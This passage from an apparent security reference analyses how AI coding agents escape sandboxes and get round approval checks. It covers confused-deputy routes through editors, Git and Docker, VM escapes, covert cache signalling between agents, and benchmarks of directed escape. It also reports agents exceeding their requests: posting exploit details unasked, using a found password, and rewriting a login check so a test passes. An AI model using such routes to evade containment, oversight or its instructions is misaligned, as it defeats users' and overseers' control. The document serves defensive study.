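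The second flaw, CVE-2026-21852, exposed the user's API key, a secret that identifies an account and lets its holder run up charges on it. A project's settings could change the address where Claude Code sends its requests for Anthropic's models. Claude Code sent several requests before the user had decided whether to trust the folder, and each one carried the key. A hostile project could have taken the key even if the user then refused. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a stolen key could also give access to files that a team keeps in a shared workspace. NIST's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* lists the versions before 2.0.65 as affected. Claude Code now sends no such requests until the user has confirmed trust.

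Rashidi's description of the first flaw as structurally a race between a check and an action is a little misleading, because the attacker didn't have to time anything and nothing changed between the two. In the notation used for paths, *t₂* came before *t₁*. Checking again just before acting would not have helped, since the user had not yet made a decision to check. The program must not act on anything in a project's files until the user answers, and its developers have to find every step of the start-up that reads those files. They had missed another such step before version 1.0.39, when plugins for Yarn, a tool that installs JavaScript packages, could run a project's code before the dialog, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025).

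All three flaws required the user to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder, which is a natural thing to do when trying to understand a newly downloaded project. The record for the first flaw listed no known exploitation when it appeared in October 2025. Anthropic fixed that flaw 19 days after Check Point reported it, and fixed the API key leak after two months.

Check Point's first report to Anthropic concerned users who did accept the dialog. The dialog warned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", which suggested that it would ask again before doing so. Claude Code then ran hooks defined in the project without asking again. Users had given their approval before the hooks ran, but they had agreed to less than Claude Code went on to do. Anthropic responded by making the warning more explicit.

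### An approval attached to a name

Cursor asks the user for approval when it first finds an MCP server in a project's configuration, which lists each server's name and the command that starts it. In versions up to 1.2.4, Cursor recorded only that the user had approved a server with that name. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) showed that if somebody later changed the command, Cursor ran the new one every time the user opened the project, without asking again.

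INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) confirms this and adds that the attacker needs either write access to a shared repository in which the user has already approved a server, or the ability to change files on the user's machine. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* gives the flaw a severity of 7.2 and assumes an attacker with high privileges. In a company, a colleague's stolen account might give an attacker enough access.

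In this case, the gap between check and use opened when the user clicked "approve" and never closed, whereas in OpenClaw's races it was brief. The attacker could therefore wait for weeks and succeed on the first try.

Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3, thirteen days after the report. According to SC Media, that release also fixed a related flaw in which the agent's suggested edits to this configuration took effect even if the user rejected them. Charikov and colleagues report that any change to the configuration, even an added space, now triggers a new prompt. A looser comparison would spare users some pointless prompts, but developers would have to decide which differences matter, and a mistake there would be a new canonicalization bug. Exact comparison is safer for a configuration that changes rarely, but if it changed every day, users would soon stop reading the prompts.

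### From a name to an exact action

European payment rules offer a model for better approvals. *Strong customer authentication* requires the code a payer enters to be valid only for the amount and payee the payer saw, so nobody can use it for a different transaction. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) derives a test for agents from this. An approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval is tied to exactly the action that follows. An approval for a session, a tool or a server's name fails the second condition, because someone can reuse it for a different action.

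*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 fixed flaws in which an approval did not cover what the software then did. Thirteen were in OpenClaw, two in Cursor and two in Claude Code. In five of the 17, something changed after the approval. One involved Cursor's MCP servers, and the others involved a rewritten script, a command name that came to refer to a different program, a redirected symbolic link and a policy that the owner had since tightened.

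In the remaining 12, nothing changed, so rechecking for changes would not have stopped them. The approval was too narrow for the action from the start, for example because the prompt left out part of the command or the command ran on a different machine from the one the user approved. Vendors classified four of the five cases where something did change as time-of-check bugs, but MITRE files the Cursor flaw under command injection, so someone who searched the records for races would miss the case with the longest gap.

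Santos-Grueiro reports that OpenAI's toolkit for building agents ties an approval decision to one particular call and a fingerprint of its arguments. By contrast, the agent frameworks LangChain and OpenHands run an approved call without rechecking that the approval is still valid.

Even a command that exactly matches the approved one can behave unexpectedly, because it can depend on files that it doesn't mention. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) notes that the fixes in released products either tie the approval to a single script or ask again when a trusted entry changes. Neither covers everything the script loads. In an experiment in *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), an approved command did more than the approval covered in 9 of 20 ordinary runs with no attacker, although Wang had set up the project so that this could happen. Some researchers propose tying an approval to all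 the code that a tool depends on. That would close much of this gap, but it would require a new prompt whenever any of that code is updated.

### Rechecking when the change takes effect

An approval can also lapse because its owner withdraws it. Santos-Grueiro tested how agents respond in 18 tasks whose instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on. The table gives the share of runs in which three recent models finished the task without valid authorization.

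| Model | No signal | Agent received a notice | Agent could query the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

(The totals for Fable are smaller because Anthropic's service declined to answer some of the requests.)

These models almost always respected a withdrawal that they knew about. When they could check for one, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet did so in only 12. The results in the first column look worse than they are, since in 22 of the 36 runs without a signal the agent could not have discovered the withdrawal. This is a reason to have the service that performs the write check the approval, because it can do so at the moment of writing.

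The service has to check the right combination of facts. Suppose Ana approved an edit to version 7 of a document. The document has since moved on to version 8, for which she gave a second approval and then withdrew it. A careless check finds one approval still in force (the first) and one that names the current version (the second), and lets the edit through, although Ana has no valid approval for version 8. In symbols, the careless check asks whether

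∀ condition ∃ approval that meets it,

when it should ask whether

∃ approval that meets every condition.

Santos-Grueiro built a monitor that applies the second test, and used a computer to prove that it never accepts such a mixture, as long as the services supplying the facts are honest and label them correctly. The monitor added less than a millisecond on average to a write that took about 50 milliseconds.

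A check at the moment of writing still has to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares three rules for an agent's write to a database that another program has just changed. The strictest rule blocks the write if anything has changed. A version check blocks it if the relevant record has changed. A condition check tests only whether the facts that make the action safe still hold, such as whether a data snapshot has passed validation.

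All three rules stopped every unsafe write in the main test. When the change was harmless, the strictest rule blocked every write, the version check blocked 80%, and the condition check blocked none. The agent finished its task safely in 74% of all trials with the condition check, 38% with the version check, and 29% with the strictest rule. The same trade-off probably applies to Jiang and colleagues' browser monitor, which works more like a version check. A monitor given the user's price limit could check only the price, not the advertisements.

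The condition check can miss hazards that its list of conditions doesn't cover. Zheng and colleagues added five such hazards, and all five got past it. The version check let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions when it relied on the version number that the model wrote in its request, because some models wrote a wrong number that happened to match the changed record. When the check used a number that the harness had recorded as the agent read the data, it let through no unsafe writes.

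## Trusted programs that act on what the agent wrote

An approved command can depend on files that nobody approved. Many programs on a developer's computer also read project files and act on them automatically, so often there is no command to approve.

Suppose Ana has an agent turn her recipes into a small website. The agent runs in a sandbox and can write only in `recipes`, the project's folder. Ana's code editor runs outside the sandbox. When she opens the project, the editor runs the start-up command listed in a settings file in that folder. The agent can change this file, so it can choose the command that the editor runs the next time Ana opens the project. That command runs with Ana's full authority and can read `recipes-private`.

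The editor is a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's example. The sandbox correctly allowed the write because the agent may change anything in `recipes`, and the operating system correctly let the editor run a command because the editor runs with Ana's permissions. But the command came from the agent, and the system had no record of that when the command ran.

### What Pillar Security found

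The security company Pillar Security spent several months looking for such routes in Cursor, Codex, and Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI and code editor Antigravity. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) trace most of the results to one mistaken assumption, that an agent which can write only inside the project cannot affect the host. They argue that project files on developers' computers are "often executable infrastructure".

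| Product | What the product wrongly trusted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A Python program inside the project | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Cursor | Git settings kept in an unusual place | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Hooks in Claude Code's format | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Docker Desktop, running outside the sandbox | Cursor fixed it in 3.0.0; OpenAI called it informational; the Gemini CLI team called it documented |
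| Codex | A command that seemed safe from its name | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Antigravity | A task file that the editor later ran | Google accepted it as valid but downgraded it |
| Antigravity | A sandbox policy that allowed whatever it didn't forbid | Google accepted it as valid but downgraded it |

Counting each product separately gives nine cases, of which the vendors fixed five. Pillar's summary marks the Docker finding as fixed, but it was fixed only in Cursor. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors have patched, while Google "downgraded its two and moved on". That count is too high, since the four products come from three companies, including Google, and Pillar lists fixes only from Cursor and OpenAI.

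Cohen and colleagues say that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program would later use. This clearly describes four of the seven findings, the first three in the table and Antigravity's task file. In the fifth, Docker takes requests directly from the agent. The remaining two resemble the failures of command lists. Codex ran a Git command without approval because the command's name suggested that it only reads, although some arguments make it do more. Antigravity's macOS policy was an incomplete denylist of operations.

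### Three ways into Cursor

Cursor comes with a Python extension that searches each project for copies of Python and runs them to learn their versions. The extension runs outside the sandbox, but the agent could replace a program the extension was about to run. Lisichkin (2026), in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, explains that the extension recognizes a Python environment by the files in it, whatever the folder's name, so blocking the agent from writing to the folders where projects usually keep Python would not fix the problem. In Lisichkin's tests, the extension ran planted programs from folders with unrelated names.

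A similar flaw involved Git, the program that records a project's history, which can run other programs automatically, depending on its settings. Before version 2.5, Cursor did not properly protect those settings, so an agent could get a command run outside the sandbox without any action by the user. Intruder lists that flaw with a severity of 9.9. Git can also keep its settings outside the usual folder. Cohen (2026), in *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, reports that Cursor protected the usual path but not the alternatives, and version 3.0.0 closed that gap.

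Both cases are closely related to the canonicalization bugs in folder checks. In each, the sandbox's rule identified a dangerous file by its name, while the program that used the file determined what kind of file it was by other means. Resolving the path first would not have helped, because the path was unambiguous.

The third route was a compatibility feature in Cursor, which read Claude Code's hook settings as well as its own. It ran a project's hooks without asking the user, for example at the end of the agent's turn. Either a malicious project or the agent itself could supply the settings file, according to *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Cohen (2026) warns in *The hook was already in the workspace* that developers easily overlook settings they support only for compatibility with another product. Cursor's advisory rates the flaw's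 severity at 8.5.

NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026) gives the Python flaw a severity score of 7.7 and lists it as fixed in version 3.1.2, so that is the first version with all of Cursor's fixes from the series. The record appeared on August 11, three weeks after Pillar published the details.

Other vendors have made the same mistake. Check Point Research reported a flaw that let a project's files redirect Codex to settings inside the project, and OpenAI fixed it thirteen days later, in August 2025. Claude Code's sandbox let a command create a symbolic link pointing outside the workspace, according to Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code*. When Claude Code's own process, which runs outside the sandbox, later wrote to a path containing that link, the write landed outside the workspace.

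Even collecting the agent's finished work requires a trusted program. Imperva's *CopyEscape* describes a flaw in the command that copies files out of a Docker container. A hostile container could make the command create or overwrite files outside the folder the user chose. The equivalent command for Docker Sandboxes had the same flaw. A user who kept the agent in a container throughout the task could therefore still lose that protection when copying out the result.

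### Three answers to one report

Docker Desktop, which many developers use to run containers on a Mac, keeps a background service running that has much more authority than a sandboxed agent and can reach the user's home folder. The sandboxes of Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI restricted the agent's own processes, but *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) showed that an agent with network access could ask the Docker service to act for it. macOS treats a connection to this service as network access, so users who granted that access to let the agent download packages unknowingly let it use Docker too.

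Lisichkin sent nearly identical reports to the three teams. Cursor rated the flaw as high severity and fixed it. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026) confirms that an agent could read and change the user's home folder without a further prompt. OpenAI agreed the behavior was unintended and paid for the report, but classified it as informational and declined to issue a CVE because the problem depended on the user's settings. It said Codex's current permission model blocks such services unless the user explicitly allows them. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk.

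Cursor could have given OpenAI's answer, since its users also had to turn on network access before the flaw worked. OpenAI's rule is reasonable when a user allows Docker by name, because that user has made a decision about Docker. But Lisichkin's test only had network access turned on, which doesn't involve a decision about Docker. The Gemini CLI team's answer is the weakest of the three, because a warning helps users who read it but doesn't limit what an injected agent can do when the user hasn't.

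### SharedRoot and the whole disk

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs locally in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's aim for its sandboxes, "a hard boundary on what an agent can reach", and its example that nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox if the credentials never entered it.

On the Mac, Cowork's virtual machine had a writable connection to the host's entire file system, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. To exploit it, the agent first needed administrator (root) rights inside the virtual machine, which it could get through a flaw in Linux. The company Accomplish AI used this method to read files across the Mac, including cloud credentials and the keys for logging in to other computers. It named the attack SharedRoot, disclosed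 it on July 23, 2026, and estimated that roughly 500,000 people were running Cowork locally on a Mac.

According to the researchers' account in Techzine, the agent needed only one short instruction to carry out the whole attack, so a prompt injection could realistically trigger it. This doesn't show that Claude would attempt the attack unasked.

The Linux flaw had a severity of 7.8, and a patch for it appeared in mid-June. The patch protects Cowork only once it is installed in the copy of Linux inside the virtual machine. The larger mistake, which the patch doesn't fix, was attaching the whole disk. The host's file-sharing service would fetch any file for whoever had root rights inside the virtual machine, so the next flaw that grants those rights will also allow an escape. Sharing only the folders the user had chosen for the task would have limited the damage from every such flaw.

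Anthropic now runs Cowork in the cloud by default. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* counts this as a partial mitigation, because anyone who still runs it locally has to tighten the settings themselves.

### Armadin's report and the attacker's starting point

On March 20, Armadin, another security company, had reported a different chain of flaws in Cowork on Windows. According to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), one part of the chain let an attacker run commands as root inside Cowork's sandbox and get past its isolation layer, and a second flaw let the attacker remove the network restrictions. Anthropic replied four days later that the report did not qualify as a security issue, because an attacker would already need to be able to run code on the host.

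The argument against Anthropic's position is that sandboxes exist to contain code running locally, and would be unnecessary if vendors could assume that none of it was hostile.

That argument is decisive for code that starts inside the sandbox, as in SharedRoot. Anthropic's objection was about code that starts on the host, and it has some merit there. A program running under the user's account can usually read the user's files without using Cowork, so taking over the virtual machine may gain it little.

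The objection is weaker if the code on the host came from an agent. Claude Code's local MCP servers run outside its sandbox by design, and Pillar's findings all involve an agent getting something on the host to act for it. In such a chain, "local code execution" is a step in the attack, not a prerequisite. Whether Armadin's flaws matter therefore depends on what else is installed. A vendor that judges each report alone will tend to miss combinations in which one flaw supplies what the next one requires.

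### What counts as a security boundary

A boundary is well defined only when someone has stated which code is untrusted, what that code must not reach, and under which settings the limit holds. Anthropic's response to Armadin was about which code is untrusted, and OpenAI's response on Docker was about the settings. Google instead downgraded the Antigravity findings because it judged them "difficult to exploit", since an attacker would need social engineering or a user who trusts a repository containing a prompt injection. That difficulty can justify a lower score or a slower fix, but it has no bearing on whether the agent escaped the sandbox.

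The coding-agent category at Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026 is a useful comparison because its organizers had to settle these matters before anyone submitted a flaw. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys bugs and runs the contest, required an attack to start from something the contestant controlled, such as a repository, and end with the contestant's code acting outside the agent's intended sandbox and permissions. The products ran with default settings, and the user could interact with the agent several times during the attack.

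By that standard, Armadin's chain would not qualify on its own, because it begins on the host. The Docker flaw would probably fail too, since it needed network access to be on. SharedRoot comes much closer, provided the instruction arrives by prompt injection. And a prompt injection in a repository that the user trusts, which Google gave as a reason to downgrade, is practically the contest's standard scenario. (Neither Cowork nor Antigravity was a target.)

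The contest rules exclude the "exploitation of intended functionality", but much of the disagreement is about what a vendor intended. Hooks are supposed to run commands, but Cursor's users had reason to expect a prompt before a project's hooks ran. The organizers also excluded MCP servers that don't come with the product, which keeps the contest fair to vendors but leaves out a large part of what people run. Under the default settings, Claude Code's shell sandbox is off, so an entry against Claude Code may have had only the permission layer to beat.

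### What happened on stage

Five teams attacked Codex, four attacked Claude Code and two attacked Cursor, according to Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). Both attacks on Cursor were full wins. On Codex, one attempt failed, one used a flaw OpenAI already knew about, and the rest used new flaws.

Childs (2026) reports in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* that three teams successfully attacked Claude Code, all with flaws that were not new. A team from Viettel Cyber Security succeeded on the first day with a flaw that Anthropic already knew about. The other two teams succeeded on the last day, one of them with a flaw that an earlier contestant had used. Each team earned $20,000, half the full prize.

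When several teams independently find the same flaw, there may be few such flaws left, or the teams may all be searching in the same place. Four teams are too few to tell which. The first day's result is clearer, because a flaw the vendor knew about still worked against the product in its default configuration. Vendors need time to fix reported flaws, and users remain exposed in the meantime.

Trend Micro, which owns the Zero Day Initiative, attributes the problems in all three products to similar causes. Developer tools have gained capabilities over the years that become liabilities when an agent uses them, and agents ask users to accept risks that they may not be able to judge. Pillar reached the first of these conclusions too, from different flaws.

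Two Zero Day Initiative advisories published on September 10 support this claim. *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) describes a flaw in how Codex handled configuration files. *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes the flaw that Compass Security used, which was in how Codex parsed the arguments of Git commands. Both attacks only required the user to open a malicious folder. OpenAI fixed both flaws and issued CVEs.

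OpenAI was less receptive to an earlier report from the same organization. The Zero Day Initiative (2026) reported a Codex flaw to OpenAI in February. OpenAI reproduced the behavior in April but rejected the report as outside its bug bounty program. The Zero Day Initiative replied that it didn't want a bounty and asked when a fix would come. OpenAI then said that the flaw was "not in the default Codex product surface", and the Zero Day Initiative decided to publish without a fix. Whether a flaw qualifies for a bounty is a poor guide to whether users should worry about it, and the Zero Day Initiative advised users to restrict their use of the product.

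A ruling on scope can also be wrong. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HackerOne, which handles vulnerability reports for Cursor, closed a report from the security company Mindgard as out of scope within a day. HackerOne reopened the report when Mindgard objected, and then reproduced the flaw. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April and heard nothing. Cursor's ruling on the install script that its agent downloaded twice is easier to defend, because the user had asked for the software.

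*Agent2Shell*, a 2026 CODE BLUE talk by a Pwn2Own contestant, is much more critical. Its summary calls the trust dialogs, permission prompts and sandboxes of Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI "mostly theater", citing more than 20 demonstrations in which a project's own settings ran code before those controls applied. However, the talk's test allows the user to click "Trust" once, so vendors would say that some of those users had consented. Check Point's first report raised the same question of how much a click on "Trust" covers.

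### Giving the helper only the requester's authority

Cohen proposes two fixes for the hook flaw that apply to most of these cases. The milder one is to treat any file that can start a command as a command. A new or changed hook would then need its own approval, and the prompt would name both the command and the file it came from. This works when the vendor knows which files can start commands. The Python and Git flaws show how easily a vendor can miss some, and every extension a user installs may add another.

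The stronger repair is to run the helper under the agent's own limits. Write *A(x)* for everything that *x* may do. (The notation is again this reference's own.) If a helper *h* acts on material that came from the parties *w₁* to *wₖ*, it should be able to do only

*A(h)* ∩ *A(w₁)* ∩ … ∩ *A(wₖ)*.

Ana's editor may read `recipes-private` but the agent may not, so under this rule a command that the agent put in the settings file could not read `recipes-private` either, even when the editor runs it. The rule works even if nobody recognizes the settings file as dangerous. It would have stopped the Python, Git and hook flaws.

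Applying it requires a record of who wrote each file. Cohen and colleagues recommend that products track whether the user, the repository or the agent created it. (Pillar sells software that monitors these handoffs, so it stands to gain from the advice, but the advice seems sound.) Authorship quickly becomes unclear, because agents edit files that people wrote and people copy files that agents wrote. The cautious choice is to count a file as the agent's once the agent has touched it. In a busy project, that soon covers nearly every file, so most helpers would run inside the sandbox. This isn't a problem for a program that only checks which version of Python is installed.

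Background services need different treatment because they carry out requests under their own authority and can't easily run inside the agent's sandbox. The simplest policy is to block each service unless the user allows it, which OpenAI says Codex now does. If the agent needs Docker, the service would have to check each request against the agent's limits, not its own. The package server that relayed requests for OpenAI's agents in 2026 also acted under its own authority, but on a network instead of a desktop.

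None of these repairs can be complete, because people use coding agents to write programs they intend to run. Ana will eventually publish her website, and the code the agent wrote will then run with whatever authority she gives it. A sandbox can reasonably guarantee that the code doesn't run with that authority until she decides it should. The flaws in Cursor's Python, Git and hook features broke that guarantee, because opening a project or finishing a turn was enough to trigger them. Staging the agent's changes, as YoloFS does, would help, though its designers did not test this use. A helper on the host would keep reading the old version of a settings file until the user accepted the new one. The user would still have to notice that one changed line among the recipes was a command.

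## What evaluations measure: told to escape, or left to choose

Researchers found nearly all the flaws described so far by looking for them. How often a model would use one on its own depends on its ability (whether it can get past a control when it tries) and its tendency (how often it tries without being asked). Reports often don't separate the two, so a headline about a model that "escaped its sandbox" may describe a model that was told to escape.

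Suppose a model tries to get round a control in a share *t* of ordinary tasks, and a share *s* of those attempts succeed. (The notation is again this reference's own.) The share of tasks that end in an unprompted bypass is then

*t* × *s*.

A directed escape test tells the model to escape, which fixes the attempt rate *t* at 1, and estimates the success rate per attempt, *s*. A model that tries in one task out of 1,000 and succeeds a fifth of the time escapes in one task out of 5,000. A better-behaved successor that tries half as often but succeeds four times as often escapes in one task out of 2,500.

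Something like this may have happened with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release in April 2026, largely because of its hacking skills. On tests that isolate a model's decisions, every version of it appeared less risky than Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *System Card* (2026). Anthropic still thought the model probably posed more alignment-related risk than any it had released before, because it can do more and people supervise it less closely.

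### SandboxEscapeBench

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In each of the 18 tasks, a model has a command line inside a container and must read a file on the computer outside. That computer is a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still inside a second sandbox.

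The researchers planted a known type of weakness in every task:

| Layer | Tasks | Example of a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration (software that manages many containers) | 4 | An account with too many permissions |
| Runtime (software that starts and runs containers) | 8 | A container with control of the Docker service |
| Kernel (the core of the operating system) | 6 | An old flaw that nobody has patched |

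The prompt sets escape as the goal, so the model does not have to decide whether to escape. It describes the work as authorized security research and permits anything necessary, but does not reveal the weakness. A security expert rated the tasks' difficulty from 1, for mistakes that a professional could exploit in under ten minutes, to 5, for flaws that would take an hour or two.

Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models, with five runs per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). The large models usually escaped at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of runs, and no model succeeded at level 4 or 5. Many runs cost about $1. Each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

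Within two months, newer models had done much better, with a limit 40 times as high:

| Model | Token limit per run | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% |

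(The last three percentages follow from the number of failures in 90 runs.)

Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts, which is why Marchand and colleagues call the benchmark saturated. They contrast this 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5, but the 56% counts single runs. On single runs, which make for a fairer comparison, Mythos Preview succeeded 84% of the time and Opus 4.5 roughly half, and some of that gain presumably came from the larger budget. In all 14 of its failed runs, Mythos Preview crashed the sandbox while attacking it. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because, in real use, it would attract attention and end the agent's access.

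The public tasks no longer distinguish between the strongest models, though AISI keeps a private set for its own tests. AISI qualifies its main finding, saying that models can reliably escape common misconfigurations "when prompted to do so".

### Willingness in an ability score

Even when a model is told to escape, its score doesn't measure ability alone. GPT-5.2 scored well below the older GPT-5, and Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its budget in 92% of its failed runs, and it used refusal language in about 46% of all its runs, often while asking for authorization. Opus 4.5 never gave up early. GPT-5.2's score of 27% therefore probably underestimates what it could do. The score is also poor evidence that GPT-5.2 would stay within a sandbox during ordinary work, since a model may decline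 to hack on request and still work around an obstacle that keeps it from finishing a program.

During development, models also found four unplanned ways out. Two relied on default login details that the researchers had left on the virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues conclude that capable models search opportunistically for any route to the goal. This is useful evidence of persistence, but the prompt had permitted anything necessary, so the models weren't ignoring any limit they had been given.

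When the prompt named the weakness, Opus 4.5's success roughly doubled on the hard tasks, while GPT-5's barely changed. For some models, then, finding the weakness is a large part of the difficulty, and a published advisory could give them much of the same help.

### How well the tasks match the three kinds of flaw

Most of the 18 tasks involve excessive permissions or faults deep in the kernel, and they cover naming, timing and deputy flaws unevenly.

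The task that best matches a naming flaw uses an old bug in the copy command of Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. The bug combines path traversal with symbolic links, much like the Docker flaw that Imperva reported. The task is at level 4, so none of the first nine models solved it, but Mythos Preview later did at least once.

The timing example is Dirty COW, a well-known race in how the Linux kernel handles memory. OpenClaw's race instead involved a file that a program had just checked by name.

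Deputy flaws are better represented. In one level 1 task, the container can send commands to the Docker service. Pillar Security found a similar flaw in three coding agents. The large models completed such tasks easily.

No task includes an agent harness with a permission layer, an allowlist or a saved approval. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model could find the prefix mistake in the Filesystem server or exploit the race condition in OpenClaw, though a model that can chain kernel flaws could probably understand either one.

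### Three rounds against a virtual machine

A virtual machine normally isolates an agent better than a container does. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes a test by the security company Trail of Bits, which had preview access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber. Dinaburg told the agent that it was in a contest and had to break out of a virtual machine and read a file on the host.

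| Round | Condition of the host | What the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not fully updated | A recently disclosed kernel flaw | The host froze after about an hour |
| 2 | Latest kernel for Debian 12, an older Linux release | Two public flaws in a networking library, both still present in Debian 12 | Escape |
| 3 | Newest emulator and networking library, built from source | Three previously unknown flaws and one known bug that Debian had not fixed | Escape |

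Dinaburg counts three escapes and has "no doubt" that the first attack would have worked after more revision. That round would have been a failure under SandboxEscapeBench's rules.

The agent had little human help. Dinaburg restarted the computer when it froze and updated the software between rounds, which made the task harder. The agent worked for about 12 hours at a stretch, abandoned approaches that failed, and kept a log of its findings as instructed.

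Other conditions helped the agent more. It ran on the host and logged in to the virtual machine, because Dinaburg expected its attacks to crash the virtual machine. An agent confined inside would probably have found it harder to learn about the host. Dinaburg accepted the risk that the agent would cheat because someone could audit the final attack. The host also ran without some protections against processor flaws, but the agent's attempt to exploit this was too unreliable.

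The flaws were mainly in the kernel and in QEMU, the program that emulates the virtual machine's hardware, and none came from mishandled file names or stale approvals. The test also used only one computer and three rounds, too few to estimate a success rate.

Dinaburg concludes that people can no longer assume a virtual machine will contain a sufficiently advanced agent. That seems right for an agent that spends hours trying to get out. In April, according to Anthropic, outside testers found that an early version of Mythos Preview could escape by exploiting known weaknesses and misconfigurations, but it found no new exploit in a properly configured and patched sandbox. Four months later, GPT-5.6-Cyber did find new flaws, but the sandboxes differed, so the models may not explain all of the difference in results.

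### OpenAI's attacks on its own defenses

OpenAI ran the directed test that comes closest to a deputy flaw in working infrastructure. *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (Lakshmanan, 2026) reports that the company set agents to attack its own research systems. OpenAI also paused training of its most powerful models in late September 2026, after an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured network service.

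The agents found ways to escape from virtual machines and to make OpenAI's internal services fetch web addresses for them. The second is a confused deputy problem, like the approved server that let data out of Vercel's sandbox. One test assumed that the agent had already taken over a host machine, so it covered only the later part of an escape route.

In another experiment, OpenAI prompted agents in separate virtual machines to exchange test secrets without a network connection or a shared writable file. The agents did so by signaling through the processor's cache, which file permissions and network filters don't control.

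OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with stronger controls and, for now, no live internet access. It did not publish a count of attempts from which *s* could be calculated, but removing internet access is a precaution that doesn't require a good estimate of *s* or *t*.

### What Mythos Preview was asked to do, and what it added

One test of an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was already using internally, mixed ability and tendency. A simulated user told the model to try to escape from a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher running the test.

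The user had asked the model to escape the sandbox and message the researcher, and it did both. To do so, it worked out a multi-step attack that gave it broad internet access from a system that should have reached only a few services. It then emailed the researcher.

Without being asked, the model also posted details of its attack on several obscure but public websites, apparently to demonstrate its success. It needed no further bypass to do this, because it had already opened the connection on request, but the posts could have helped strangers repeat the attack.

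The escape is therefore evidence about *s*, and the post is evidence about what a model may do beyond its instructions, though one episode can't show how often that happens. Anthropic adds that the secured computer was separate from the system that held the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and that the model did not demonstrate access to those weights or to any internal systems.

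### Exceeding a request and getting past a control

Much of the research on tendency measures behavior closer to that public post than to the escape. Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if the user's request did not authorize it and it either changed something or read a file marked as sensitive. A bypass also requires a control that should have stopped the action.

| | The request covers the action | The request does not cover it |
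|---|---|---|
| **The controls permit it** | Ordinary work | Overreach, such as deleting the only copy of some passwords while tidying a folder |
| **The controls should stop it** | Directed escape, such as Mythos Preview's email to the researcher | Unprompted bypass |

(The public post doesn't fit neatly. The sandbox should have stopped it, but the user had asked the model to defeat the sandbox.)

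Qu and colleagues' experiment belongs almost entirely in the top row. They turned off confirmation prompts in all four products and Codex's own sandbox, which left little for an agent to bypass.

In one run, Claude Code was asked to deploy a service. It searched the user's command history, found a database password and used it. That was well outside the request, but no rule protected the file. In another, a user asked for a failing test to pass, and the agent rewrote the program's login check so that it admitted everyone. This disabled a control in the user's program, in a file the agent was free to edit, but left the agent's own limits unchanged. A repeat of the experiment recorded no overreach by any of the products in the 13 scenarios about gaining administrator rights.

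*SNARE* (2026), a related benchmark, uses the same definition and scores task completion separately. In one run, Claude Code completed a database task but also opened a settings file outside the task's scope and copied the address of a live database into its output. The run counted as both a success and a case of overreach. *SNARE* adapts its scenarios to elicit this behavior, so its rates would be a poor guide to how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use.

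### Where the 17.1% comes from

The 17.1% figure that Rashidi cites comes from a pilot with 76 scenarios, not from the main set of 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of each prompt, identical except that one included a block headed "Scope of consent", which stated what the agent was authorized to do.

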